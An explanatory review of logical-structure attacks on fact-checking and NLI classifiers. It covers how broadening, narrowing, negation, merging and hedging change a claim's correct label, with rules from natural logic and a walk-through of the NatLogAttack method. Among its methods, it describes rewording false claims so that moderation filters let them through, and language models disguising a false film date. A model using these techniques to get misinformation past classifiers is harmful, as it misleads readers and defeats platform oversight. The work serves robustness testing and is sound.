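# Attacks on text classifiers that change the logical structure of a claim: scope, negation and merged claims

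## What these attacks change and which classifiers they target

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as toxic or not toxic. Social media platforms use classifiers to filter posts before or instead of review by a human moderator. Researchers have also built classifiers that check factual claims, because people post claims faster than human fact-checkers can read them.

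Text classifiers make mistakes, and a writer can provoke some of them on purpose. Much of the research on such attacks concerns spelling and vocabulary. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys 38 attacks on claims, 22 of which work on single characters or words. A logical-structure attack leaves most of the words in place but alters the claim's scope (how much it covers), its negation, or its combination with other claims, to make the classifier give a wrong label.

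A fact-checking classifier gives a claim one of three labels: Supported if the evidence backs the claim, Refuted if the evidence contradicts it, and Not Enough Information if the evidence does neither. For a claim about the film *Reign Over Me*, the only evidence might be the sentence "Reign Over Me is a 2007 American drama film."

| Version | Claim | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2007. | Supported |
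| Typo | Reign Over Me is an Amercian film made in 2007. | Supported |
| Synonym swap | Reign Over Me is an American movie made in 2007. | Supported |
| Broadened | Reign Over Me is an American film made in the 2000s. | Supported |
| Narrowed | Reign Over Me is an American film made in March 2007. | Not Enough Information |
| Single negation | Reign Over Me is not an American film made in 2007. | Refuted |
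| Double negation | It is not true that Reign Over Me is not an American film made in 2007. | Supported |
| Merged | Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2007 and stars Adam Sandler. | Not Enough Information |

The typo and the synonym leave the content of the claim alone. The other five edits change its logical form, and for three of them the correct label changes too. (Adam Sandler did star in the film, but the evidence sentence doesn't mention the cast, so it can't settle the merged claim.)

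A classifier that relies on shared words would probably mislabel the merged claim as Supported, since most of the claim matches the evidence. One that has learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction would wrongly label the double negation Refuted.

*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to score rewritten claims, uses the false claim "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010" as its leading example.

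### Classifiers that compare and classifiers that read one text

Many classifiers output a score and assign a label based on whether the score passes a threshold, typically 0.5. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes a case in which changing one word moved the score across the threshold. A small neural network had labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda, with 94.76% certainty. An attack program tried 26 rewordings before it replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the network then labelled the sentence as not propaganda, with 54.65% certainty. Przybyła and colleagues count this as a small change in meaning, but it turns a concession into a reason, so even this one-word swap affects the logic of the sentence.

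That network's only input was the sentence. Toxicity filters and many fake-news detectors also score a text alone. In the news task that Przybyła and colleagues used, the classifier processes a whole article but cannot check its facts. The training labels came from journalists' assessments of the outlets, so the classifier can learn only how partisan outlets write. The correct label hardly depends on whether the text is true. A sentence can use a propaganda technique and be true, and some rumours turn out to be accurate. Negating one claim inside a partisan article may make that claim true without changing the article's correct label.

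Fact-checking classifiers take a claim and some evidence and label the relation between them. This makes them similar to systems for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "made in 2007" entails "made in the 2000s", but not the other way round. Przybyła and colleagues treat checking a claim against given evidence as essentially NLI, and *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) describes three-way NLI as similar to fact verification. For these classifiers, the correct label depends mostly on the claim's logic, and a single "not" can reverse it.

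### FEVER and the steps of automated fact-checking

Most experiments on attacked claims use FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. Annotators wrote short factual claims from individual sentences, then altered them in six ways: rephrasing, negating, substituting something similar, substituting something dissimilar, making the claim more specific, and making it more general. In a separate stage, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled every claim Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Information.

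The labelling standard is a little looser than entailment, because annotators judged whether the selected sentences gave them strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. The guidelines cover many borderline cases. For example, a sentence that gives a different value refutes a claim only if just one value is possible. A film has only one year, so "2007" refutes "made in 2010". But a person can hold two citizenships, so a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", and the advised label is Not Enough Information. Agreement among five annotators was 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples and found 91.2% correct, with most errors in the chosen evidence rather than the label.

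The FEVER guidelines call a claim "more specific" if it implies the original and "more general" if the original implies it. The training data therefore includes narrowed and broadened claims, but far fewer examples of the other structures in the table above. Annotators were told to put one fact in each claim and to avoid cautious wording such as "might be" or "it is reported that". They also kept negating claims by just adding "not", so the designers made the interface highlight the word to discourage this. When a FEVER-trained classifier misclassifies a merged or doubly negated claim, a lack of similar training examples is therefore one plausible cause, and the error doesn't necessarily show that such classifiers can't handle the logic.

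*Fool Me Twice* (2021) criticizes FEVER for including many broad or nonsensical claims. Few people would spread the two examples it cites, "The Shining was directed" (Supported) and "Toy Story is incapable of being a film" (Refuted).

Assigning the label is only one step in a working system. Liu and colleagues describe four:

1. Claim detection picks out statements that are specific enough to check and worth checking.
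2. Evidence retrieval searches a collection of documents for relevant passages.
3. Verdict prediction assigns the label.
4. Justification production writes an explanation, in the systems that offer one.

*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which introduces the competition held on the dataset, names the search for evidence as a key difference from NLI, where the system is given its premise. Early systems also lost most of their accuracy in this search. The first FEVER system fetched five documents, kept five sentences and passed them to an NLI model. It labelled 50.91% of test claims correctly, and 31.87% when it also had to produce the right evidence. Thorne and colleagues analysed 961 failures by hand and found that retrieval had returned no correct evidence in 58% of them.

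An edited claim can cause errors in both the retrieval step and the verdict step, because the claim is also the search query. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting FEVER claims in a chatty style cut the share of evidence that one retriever found from 90% to 72.2%. Cen and colleagues hold the evidence fixed and rewrite only the claim, so any change in the answer comes from the verdict step.

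The 2010 claim illustrates how much depends on the evidence. *ReAct* (2022), a paper on language models that alternate written reasoning with searches, includes the claim as a FEVER item with the reference label Refuted. The model that both searched and reasoned answered correctly. The versions that only reasoned or only searched both answered Supported, even though the claim had not yet been altered.

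Newer fact-checkers use a large language model to run the whole process and search the open web. Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, consider these systems far more robust to character and word edits than older classifiers, which use fixed document collections. If this is right, attackers will have more reason to change the structure of a claim as those simpler edits stop working.

### Measuring an attack, and what the attacker can see

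Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim classifier. The usual measure of damage is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the victim gives a wrong label. Cen and colleagues count only claims that the victim labelled correctly before the rewrite:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(C′ᵢ, Eᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

N is the number of original claims the victim classified correctly, C′ᵢ is the rewritten claim, Eᵢ the evidence, f the victim and yᵢ the correct label of the original claim. The bracket is 1 when the victim's answer differs from yᵢ and 0 otherwise. Cen and colleagues began with 400 Refuted claims from FEVER. Their older victim, built on BERT (a small language model from 2018), classified 331 of them correctly, and their larger one, built on Gemma-7B, classified 375 correctly. If 100 rewrites fooled each victim, the rate would be 30% for the BERT model and 27% for the Gemma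 model.

*Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) defines the "potency" of a set of attacks as the average error rate over all the systems tested, multiplied by the share of submitted claims that are grammatical and correctly labelled. Potency includes claims that a system might have got wrong anyway, so it isn't directly comparable to a success rate.

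Results also depend on what the attacker knows about the classifier. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access can also read its internals and work out which words most influence the decision. Przybyła and colleagues think neither is realistic for a platform's filter, so they use a grey-box setting, in which the attacker can see the classifier's scores and knows its general type and training data.

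Even black-box access may be limited in practice. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) estimates that social media let one user submit 10 to 100 posts a day, which allows little trial and error. Ou and colleagues have their attacker practise on a substitute system first.

Logical edits need less access to the target classifier than most attacks do, because a person can write them in advance. Thorne and Vlachos wrote 65 rewriting rules after counting common phrases in the FEVER training claims. Cen and colleagues gave their rewriting models one attempt per claim, with no feedback from the target classifier.

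### Who rewrites claims, and what the new label is

The most obvious users of these attacks are people who want to spread a false claim. When a platform removes a post, its author has a reason to reword it and try again, and Przybyła and colleagues build their tests around that situation. Testers write the same kinds of sentence to find weaknesses in classifiers. The second FEVER competition invited "breakers" to submit claims that would defeat the systems, so that "fixers" could repair them. *AdvERSEM* (Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein, 2025) changes the semantic structure of sentences to test language models that check whether another model's answer is grounded in its source.

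People make a third group of changes without trying to fool a classifier. They hedge ("reportedly made in 2010"), join two facts in one sentence, or repeat a claim to deny it. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) includes typos, single negations and double negations among the edits that social-media users make as a claim spreads. The systems it studies look for an existing fact-check that fits a new post. A negated claim still needs the same fact-check, so adding "not" doesn't change the right answer in that task, but a classifier that gives verdicts must reverse its answer.

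The central difficulty with logical-structure attacks is that an edit may change the correct label by design. Somebody then has to work out the new label, and the rules for doing so depend on where in the sentence the edit falls. A typo almost never changes the meaning of a sentence, so the tester can keep the old label and count any change in the classifier's answer as an error. Keeping the old label is riskier with paraphrases. Thorne and Vlachos cite an earlier attack in which about a fifth of the automatic "paraphrases" were not paraphrases.

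Suppose an attacker broadens the false claim to "Reign Over Me is an American film made in the twenty-first century", and the classifier switches from Refuted to Supported. This counts as a success under the formula above, because yᵢ is still the old label. But the new claim is true, so the classifier is right, and the attacker is no closer to convincing readers that the film was made in 2010.

Cen and colleagues report a real case of the same error. When asked to disguise the 2010 claim, the language model Mistral-7B gave the year as 2007 and added a rumour about filming in 2005. The victim classifier changed its answer, but the rewrite no longer made the original false claim. GPT-4.1 kept the year 2010 but attributed it to insider reports, which Cen and colleagues accept as the same claim. A stricter reader could object that the sentence is now about what reports indicated, and that the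 evidence contains nothing about reports. Anyone checking whether a rewrite still makes the original claim has to decide cases like this one.

Automatic relabelling can produce wrong labels. Thorne and Vlachos wrote their negation rules to swap the Supported and Refuted labels, and one template turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born". The swap works for a true claim, because a person with a birthplace was born. But if a claim is false only because it names the wrong town, the rule as written would label "X was never born" Supported.

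## How a change in logical form changes the correct label

The label for "X was never born" was wrong because a rule swapped Supported and Refuted whenever a template applied, regardless of the logical relation between the original claim and the rewrite. A tester can do better by checking whether the original entails the rewrite, the rewrite entails the original, or the two exclude each other. This relation and the original label are often enough to determine the new label without rechecking the evidence.

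Let E be the evidence, C the original claim and C\* the rewrite. The sign ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "it is not the case that". C is Supported if E ⊨ C, Refuted if E ⊨ ¬C, and Not Enough Information if neither holds. The evidence must not contradict itself, or a claim could be Supported and Refuted at once.

### Deriving the rules

C\* is weaker than C if C ⊨ C\*, and stronger than C if C\* ⊨ C. If both hold, the claims are equivalent. They are true in exactly the same circumstances, so they always have the same correct label.

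When the rewrite is weaker, C ⊨ C\*. If the original was Supported, then E ⊨ C, so E ⊨ C\* and the rewrite is Supported too. If the original was Refuted, its label doesn't determine the rewrite's, because C\* may be true even when C is false. If the original was Not Enough Information, the rewrite can't be Refuted, because any evidence that refutes C\* also refutes C (¬C\* ⊨ ¬C). But the rewrite may become Supported, since a weaker claim needs less evidence.

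A stronger rewrite C\* entails the original claim C. If E ⊨ ¬C, then E ⊨ ¬C\*, so a Refuted claim stays Refuted. A Supported claim may lose its support, because the evidence may not cover what the rewrite adds. A Not Enough Information claim can become Refuted but never Supported, since any evidence that supported C\* would also support C.

Negating a claim swaps the labels Supported and Refuted. A claim C is Refuted exactly when the evidence E entails its negation (E ⊨ ¬C), and ¬C is Supported under the same condition. If E entails neither C nor ¬C, both are labelled Not Enough Information.

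| Rewrite | Original Supported | Original Refuted | Original Not Enough Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Supported | Refuted | Not Enough Information |
| Weaker | Supported | Open | Supported or Not Enough Information |
| Stronger | Open | Refuted | Refuted or Not Enough Information |
| Negation | Refuted | Supported | Not Enough Information |

"Open" means that all three labels are possible and somebody has to compare the rewrite with the evidence.

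The next table applies each row to claims of the form "Reign Over Me is an American film made in ...", showing only the ending of each claim. The evidence sentence is the same as before ("Reign Over Me is a 2007 American drama film").

| Rewrite | Original | Examples of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 2007 (Supported), 2010 (Refuted) or March 2007 (Not Enough Information) | The same claim inside a double negation (label unchanged) |
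| Weaker | 2007 (Supported) | The 2000s (Supported) |
| Weaker | 2010 (Refuted) | The twenty-first century (Supported); the 2010s (Refuted); either 2010 or March 2007 (Not Enough Information) |
| Weaker | March 2007 (Not Enough Information) | 2007 (Supported); the first half of 2007 (Not Enough Information) |
| Stronger | The 2000s (Supported) | 2007 (Supported); 2005 (Refuted); March 2007 (Not Enough Information) |
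| Stronger | 2010 (Refuted) | March 2010 (Refuted) |
| Stronger | March, with no year (Not Enough Information) | March 2010 (Refuted); March 2007 (Not Enough Information) |
| Negation | 2007 (Supported) | Not 2007 (Refuted) |
| Negation | 2010 (Refuted) | Not 2010 (Supported) |
| Negation | March 2007 (Not Enough Information) | Not March 2007 (Not Enough Information) |

For someone spreading a false claim, strengthening it is safer than weakening it. A stronger version of a Refuted claim is always Refuted, and it still implies the original falsehood. Anyone who believes that the film was made in March 2010 must also believe that it was made in 2010. If a classifier labels the March claim Supported, it has made an error. Weakening the claim does not guarantee that a Supported label is wrong, because the weaker version may be true.

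The rules also hold under FEVER's labelling standard, which is looser than entailment. Suppose a claim counts as Supported when the evidence makes it at least 95% probable, and as Refuted when the evidence makes it at most 5% probable. A weaker claim is never less probable than the original and a stronger claim is never more probable, so every cell of the first table still holds. However, a claim that joins two Supported claims with "and" may not be Supported. Two independent claims that are each 95% probable are only about 90% probable together, which is below the threshold.

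The rules depend on the set of labels. Liu and colleagues describe HoVer, a dataset whose claims need evidence from several Wikipedia articles and are labeled either Supported or Not-Supported. Not-Supported covers both false claims and claims the evidence doesn't settle, so the negation of a Not-Supported claim could get either label. AVeriTeC, a collection of 4,568 real-world claims, adds a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The derivation above doesn't cover that label because it assumes consistent evidence.

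### One ordering for scope, merging and negation

The rules for strengthened and weakened claims also cover merged claims. Joining a second claim with "and" strengthens the first, because "A and B" entails A. Joining it with "or" weakens the first, because A entails "A or B".

The evidence supports the 2007 claim and refutes the 2010 claim. Adding "and stars Adam Sandler" to the 2007 claim makes it stronger, so the correct label now depends on what the evidence says about the cast. The evidence doesn't mention the cast, so the label becomes Not Enough Information. Adding the same words to the 2010 claim leaves it Refuted, whoever is in the film. With "or" instead of "and", the 2007 claim stays Supported, while the 2010 claim becomes Not Enough Information because its truth now depends only on the cast.

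Two claims that the evidence doesn't settle can combine into one that is Supported or Refuted. The evidence doesn't give the film's length, so "it runs for less than two hours" and "it runs for two hours or more" are both Not Enough Information. Joining them with "and" makes a claim that is Refuted on any evidence, because the parts contradict each other, while joining them with "or" makes one that is Supported on any evidence. Both outcomes fit the last column of the table of rules.

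Scope changes and merging both move a claim along one ordering, which runs from stronger to weaker claims. The ordering is partial because some claims can't be ranked against each other. For example, neither "made in 2007" nor "stars Adam Sandler" entails the other. Negation reverses the ordering, because ¬C\* ⊨ ¬C whenever C ⊨ C\*.

This is also why broadening a phrase does not always weaken the claim. "Reign Over Me is not an American film made in 2010" is Supported. If "the twenty-first century" replaces "2010", the phrase covers more years, but the claim rules out more, so it is stronger, and the evidence refutes it. With a second negation, the broader phrase would weaken the claim again. Linguists call a position where a more general word weakens the claim an upward context, and one where it strengthens the claim a downward context.

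### The seven relations of natural logic

Some common edits produce a claim that is neither weaker nor stronger than the original, nor its plain negation. Examples are changing "2007" to "2010" and changing "X was born in Y" to "X was never born". *NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) describes a program that attacks NLI models by rewriting the hypothesis. To decide the correct label for each rewrite, it uses a finer classification from natural logic, a way of drawing inferences directly from the words and structure of sentences without first translating them into formulas.

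The version they adopt has the seven relations that Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning set out in 2009. The definitions treat each expression as a set. A noun stands for the set of things it applies to, and a sentence can stand for the set of circumstances in which it is true. The word pairs below come from Zheng and Zhu. The last column rewrites "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2007" so that the new sentence stands in the same relation to the original.

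| Relation | Definition | Words | Rewrite of the 2007 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The sets are identical | mommy, mother | It is not true that Reign Over Me is not an American film made in 2007 |
| Forward entailment | The first set lies inside the second | bird, animal | ... is an American film made in the 2000s |
| Reverse entailment | The second set lies inside the first | animal, bird | ... is an American film made in March 2007 |
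| Negation | No overlap, and together they cover everything | human, nonhuman | ... is not an American film made in 2007 |
| Alternation | No overlap, but they leave something out | bird, dog | ... is an American film made in 2010 |
| Cover | They overlap, and together they cover everything | animal, nonhuman | ... is not an American film made in March 2007 |
| Independence | Any other case | red, weak | ... stars Adam Sandler |

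Forward and reverse entailment correspond to the weaker and stronger claims in the earlier table. The most important additions are alternation and cover, because each meets one of the two conditions for negation. Two claims related by alternation cannot both be true, and two claims related by cover cannot both be false.

Two claims in alternation can't both be true, but they can both be false. If the original is Supported, the rewrite must be Refuted. If the original is Refuted, the rewrite could be true or false. The "never born" template produces an alternation, so swapping the label is only certain to be correct when the original is Supported.

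With cover, at least one of the two claims must be true. If the original is Refuted, the rewrite is therefore Supported, but if the original is Supported, the rewrite can have any label. When the original is labeled Not Enough Information, a rewrite related by alternation can be Refuted but not Supported, and one related by cover can be Supported but not Refuted. With independence, the original's label doesn't restrict the rewrite's label.

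Which relation holds depends on facts about the world. Two different years for one film are in alternation because they can't both be right, but two citizenships, as in the Shakira example, are independent because a person can hold both. A program that treats every swapped name or number as a contradiction will produce some wrong labels.

The same relations also hold between evidence and claim, with the evidence as the NLI premise. Zheng and Zhu map equivalence and forward entailment to entailment (Supported), negation and alternation to contradiction (Refuted), and the remaining three relations to neutral (Not Enough Information). Claims with the same label can therefore relate to the evidence in different ways. For example, the claims "made in March 2007" and "stars Adam Sandler" are both neutral, but the first adds a detail to the information in the evidence and the second is about something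 else.

An attack that makes several edits has to combine their logical relations. Zheng and Zhu give the example of changing "All the kids run" to "All the boys run" and then to "All the boys sleep". The first edit weakens the claim, the second produces an alternation, and the first and last sentences are also in alternation. Other combinations are less predictable. Changing 2007 to 2010 is an alternation, but a second alternation could lead to 2005 or back to 2007, so NatLogAttack doesn't replace a word that it has already replaced in this way.

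Natural logic has limits that matter especially for merged claims. Zheng and Zhu acknowledge that it has less deductive power than first-order logic (the standard formal logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some"). For example, it can't be used to derive C from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C".

### Which relations guarantee a label

Zheng and Zhu use the relations to plan two kinds of attack. A label-preserving attack changes the hypothesis but should not change its correct label. A label-flipping attack is meant to change the correct label, and it succeeds if the victim classifier fails to predict the new one. The first two columns below give their plan, and the third shows whether it agrees with the rules derived above.

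| Correct label, before and after | Relation of old hypothesis to new | Does the relation guarantee the new label? |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, entailment | Equivalence or forward entailment | Yes |
| Contradiction, contradiction | Equivalence or reverse entailment | Yes |
| Neutral, neutral | Equivalence or reverse entailment | Only equivalence does |
| Entailment, contradiction | Negation or alternation | Yes |
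| Entailment, neutral | Reverse entailment or cover | No |
| Contradiction, entailment | Negation or cover | Yes |

(In the last row Zheng and Zhu write the second relation as one between the old hypothesis and the negation of the new one, which amounts to cover.)

The neutral-to-neutral row fails on the running example. The evidence gives no month, so "Reign Over Me is an American film made in March" is neutral. Changing "March" to "March 2010" makes the claim stronger, as the row requires, but the evidence contradicts the new claim. Strengthening a neutral hypothesis only ensures that it won't become entailed. Negating a neutral hypothesis does keep it neutral, but the plan leaves negation out.

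The entailment-to-neutral row has a similar gap. Zheng and Zhu require that the old hypothesis neither entail the new one nor rule it out. But the correct label depends on the premise, which usually contains more information than the old hypothesis. For example, "made in the 2000s" leaves both 2005 and 2007 possible, but the evidence sentence contradicts 2005 and entails 2007.

Zheng and Zhu don't let their program turn neutral pairs into entailments or contradictions, on the grounds that two sentences can be neutral in many different ways. They also don't let it turn contradictions into neutral pairs. Annotators for two standard NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, were told to label sentences about possibly unrelated events as contradictions, so two sentences with that label may not logically contradict each other. This is less likely in fact-checking, where the claim normally names its subject.

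The gaps probably did little harm to their experiments. They counted an attack as successful only if a majority of at least three human annotators agreed with the planned label, so a mislabelled rewrite would lower the reported success rate. Someone who used the same plan to produce training data without human checks would not catch the mislabelled rewrites.

### How published taxonomies sort the same edits

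Researchers rarely group attacks by entailment. Liu and colleagues sort the claim attacks in their survey by the part of the fact-checking system under attack (evidence retrieval or verdict prediction) and by the size of the edit. They list 16 attacks that generate a whole sentence, in addition to edits to characters and words. Dhole and colleagues sort the edits in AdvERSEM by whether the truth value stays the same or flips. Ou and colleagues sort ten strategies in DECEIVE-AFC by whether they disrupt the web search, the language model's reasoning, or the whole chain of steps.

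| Sorted by | Scope | Negation | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part attacked and size of edit (Liu) | Word edits: a more general or specific word (verdict); a generic term in place of a name (retrieval) | Whole sentences: rule-based negations (verdict) | Whole sentences: clauses from one Wikipedia page (verdict) or several (retrieval), or an added unverifiable clause (verdict). Word edits: an added tautology (verdict) |
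| Truth value (Dhole) | Kept: an added topic, source or smaller event | Flipped: "not" added or removed, or a word such as "barely" added | No separate category, though some added events are second claims |
| What is disrupted (Ou) | No separate category | Reasoning: double negation | Search: added background. Reasoning: irrelevant true statements. Whole chain: compound statements |

The size of an edit is a poor predictor of the correct label, though it is a reasonable way to sort attacks when studying how easily people or programs can detect them. For example, Lexical Sub., a word-level attack in the survey, replaces words with synonyms, more general words or more specific words. In an upward context, these replacements produce equivalent, weaker and stronger claims, respectively, so this one attack covers three rows of the label table.

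Sorting by size also separates edits with the same logical form. The Tautology attack appends "and true is true" to a claim three times, and the survey counts it as a word-level edit. The Conjunction attack joins clauses from a Wikipedia page, and the survey counts it as sentence generation. Both join claims with "and", but they can affect the label differently. A tautology adds no content, so the new claim is equivalent to the original, while a new factual clause usually makes the claim stronger.

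In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe Thorne and Vlachos's hand-written rules as preserving meaning, but they also list simple and complex negations among the rewrites. They say they didn't use preservation of meaning as a main category because the original studies report it unevenly, and they suggest that later taxonomies could add it.

Dhole and colleagues' division comes closest to the label rules, but they kept only Supported and Refuted claims, so it has no category for an edit that turns a Supported claim into Not Enough Information. Added detail is the main difficulty. One of the rewrites they list as keeping the truth value calls *Honeymoon* a singer's second major-label record and ends with "and it was released in 2015". A Refuted claim stays Refuted after an addition like this, but a Supported claim stays Supported only if the evidence gives the same year. Dhole and colleagues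 use GPT-4o to check that the original and the rewrite entail each other, but applied strictly, that check would reject any addition with real content.

Some of their flips are also doubtful. They give "barely noticeable" as an example of negation by degree, but something barely noticeable can still be noticed. Another rewrite turns a claim about a screenwriter's birth into "The general public doubts that" he was born on that date. The public could doubt a true date or a false one, so the new claim is independent of the old one, and evidence about his life can't show whether the new claim is true.

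Ou and colleagues intend all ten of their strategies to preserve a claim's truth value, which is why they include double negation but not single negation. Merging appears in all three of their groups because extra clauses can distract a search engine, make the model's reasoning harder or require more searches. The correct label for a merged claim depends on whether the evidence also supports the added clause, regardless of which of these effects the clause has.

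Their conditional phrasing strategy can also change the correct label. On the standard logical reading, "if the studio's records are right, the film was made in 2010" is weaker than the plain 2010 claim, because it is also true whenever the records are wrong. The evidence refutes the plain claim but doesn't mention the records, so the correct label for the conditional version is Not Enough Information.

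Arrows between labels mean different things in the survey and in Zheng and Zhu's plan. In the survey, an arrow from Supported to Refuted means that the correct label is Supported and the attacker wants the classifier to output Refuted. In Zheng and Zhu's plan, an arrow from entailment to contradiction means that the correct label has changed, so a classifier that outputs "contradiction" is right.

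## Broadening and narrowing a claim

Generalising a claim can make it weaker or stronger. Changing "Betty lives in Berlin" to "Betty lives in Germany" makes the claim weaker, since everyone who lives in Berlin also lives in Germany. Changing "Some critics liked the film" to "All critics liked the film" makes the claim stronger, since it now covers every critic. Only the first edit is sure to keep a Supported claim Supported. If the claim is negated, changing Berlin to Germany makes it stronger, since "Betty does not live in Germany" rules out Berlin and everywhere else in the country.

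Even specialist writing can blur the difference between valid and invalid ways of broadening a claim. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) describes inference in upward contexts as inductive, moving from a specific premise to a general hypothesis. That description fits both the valid step from "my cat is beautiful" to "some cat is beautiful" and the invalid step from the same premise to "all cats are beautiful".

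### Upward and downward contexts

A broader word weakens a claim in an upward context and strengthens it in a downward context. One sentence can contain both contexts, as in this example from *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019): "All workers joined for a French dinner." The phrase "French dinner" is in an upward context, so the sentence entails the weaker claim made by broadening it, "All workers joined for a dinner". The word "workers" is in a downward context, so the sentence also entails the weaker claim made by narrowing it, "All new workers joined for a French dinner".

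The word in front of a noun often determines the context for both the noun and the rest of the sentence. The table follows Yanaka and colleagues' classification.

| Word | Context of the noun | Context of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| every, each, all | Downward | Upward |
| some, a, a few, many, several | Upward | Upward |
| no, few, at most three, fewer than three | Downward | Downward |
| the, both, most | Neither | Upward |
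| exactly three | Neither | Neither |

"Neither" means that replacing a word with a broader one makes the claim neither weaker nor stronger. For example, "Most French films are short" does not entail "Most films are short", or vice versa.

Many words besides "not" and "no" create downward contexts, including "deny", "avoid", "lack of", "hardly", "rarely", "without" and "if". For example, a film released without songs was also released without French songs, so the narrower phrase gives the weaker claim. A writer can use one of these words to reverse the effect of broadening or narrowing a phrase, with no obvious negation for a classifier to detect.

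Two downward words cancel out. "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner", because "all" and "not" each reverse the direction. In sentences built only from upward and downward words, a phrase is in a downward context if an odd number of downward words govern it, and in an upward context otherwise.

### Edits that change scope

| Edit | Original | Rewrite | The rewrite is |
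|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | Some critics praised the film | All critics praised the film | Stronger |
| More general noun | It is a drama | It is a film | Weaker |
| More general noun under "not" | It is not a drama | It is not a film | Stronger |
| Dropped modifier | It is an American film | It is a film | Weaker |
| Dropped modifier after "all" | All French critics praised it | All critics praised it | Stronger |
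| Wider place | It was shot in Manhattan | It was shot in New York | Weaker |
| Added time limit | It won a prize | It won a prize in 2008 | Stronger |
| Hedge of probability | It was made in 2007 | It was probably made in 2007 | Weaker |
| Hedge of attribution | It was made in 2007 | Some suggest it was made in 2007 | Neither |

Several of these rows depend on assumptions. "All critics praised the film" entails "some critics praised the film" only if there are any critics and "some" means "at least one". In conversation, "some" often implies "not all". With that meaning, "some" and "all" exclude each other, and the edit turns a Supported claim into a Refuted one. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026), which tests whether models that read text and images understand the two words, uses the "at least one" meaning. None of its six conditions includes a "some" question about a scene in which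 every object has the colour, so it doesn't test the case where the two meanings give different answers.

Modifiers don't always narrow a noun. A French film is a film, but a cancelled film may never have been made, so dropping "cancelled" does not give a weaker claim. Zheng and Zhu acknowledge that their rules for adding and deleting modifiers therefore cannot guarantee the correct label.

Claims about rates and averages are a further problem because removing their details can produce a claim that doesn't follow from the original. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of how to detect unsupported statements in the output of language models, includes test texts in which every figure has narrow limits. In one example, the use of digital advice tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in a single quarter. A careless summary would drop the client group, the region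 and the quarter and report a 12% rise. The shorter claim doesn't follow from the original, although having fewer details makes it look weaker. The overall rise could have been 3% or 20%, so the correct label, given evidence about only the one region, is Not Enough Information.

### Hedges

A hedge limits how firmly an author commits to a claim. "Often" or "in some cases" makes the claim cover fewer cases, "probably" makes it less certain, and "some suggest that" turns it into a claim about what people have suggested.

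The first two kinds leave a true claim Supported, because the hedged version is weaker. A false claim is harder to label, because the label depends on how the hedge is read. For example, the evidence gives 2007 as the year of *Reign Over Me*. If "may have been made in 2010" means that the date is compatible with the evidence, the hedged claim is Refuted. If it means that the date is compatible with what the writer knows, a sentence about the film cannot confirm or refute it, and the label is Not Enough Information.

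Attributing a claim to others moves it further from the evidence, as in the GPT-4.1 rewrite that cited insider reports. Read literally, "Some suggest that the film was made in 2010" should be labelled Not Enough Information. But many readers will take away the false date, so a platform that wants to limit its spread has good reason to treat the hedged post like the original. The success rate of attacks that use hedges therefore depends on whether testers label hedged claims literally or like the originals. FEVER offers little guidance on this choice because its claims contain few hedges.

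Removing a hedge usually makes a claim stronger. Researchers who study scientific writing treat this as exaggeration. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) defines an overclaim as a statement that overstates the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a scientific claim, and links it to language models' tendency to leave out hedges. *RIGOURATE* (2026) trains models to score a claim against its evidence, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (overstated). Such a score can record a small change in certainty that would not show up in three labels.

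In this literature, a claim ranked as stronger does not always entail one ranked as weaker. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a four-level scale of causal claims that places "X is associated with Y" below the claim that X might cause Y under certain circumstances. But something that might cause an illness in rare circumstances need not show any measurable association with it, so moving a claim down this scale does not guarantee that it will keep a Supported label.

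### How NatLogAttack finds a rewrite

Zheng and Zhu built NatLogAttack to automate such edits. It attacks only pairs that the victim classifier labelled correctly, and works in the following steps.

1. **Choose the sentence relation.** To keep the label "entailment", for example, the old hypothesis must be equivalent to the new one or entail it.
2. **Parse the context of each word.** A parser from Stanford gives every word an ordered list. The list shows what each of the seven natural-logic relations between two words becomes at the level of the whole sentence.
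3. **Work back to the word relation.** The program finds the wanted sentence relation in that list and reads off which word relation produces it. In a downward context, a weaker sentence needs a more specific word.
4. **Generate candidates.** For a more general phrase, the program takes a broader term from WordNet (a dictionary database that links words by meaning) or deletes a modifier. For a more specific phrase, it takes a narrower term or inserts an adjective, adverb or prepositional phrase. It can also use synonyms, mutually exclusive terms and negations.
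5. **Filter by fluency.** DistilBERT, a small language model, scores how natural each sentence is, and the program keeps at most 100.
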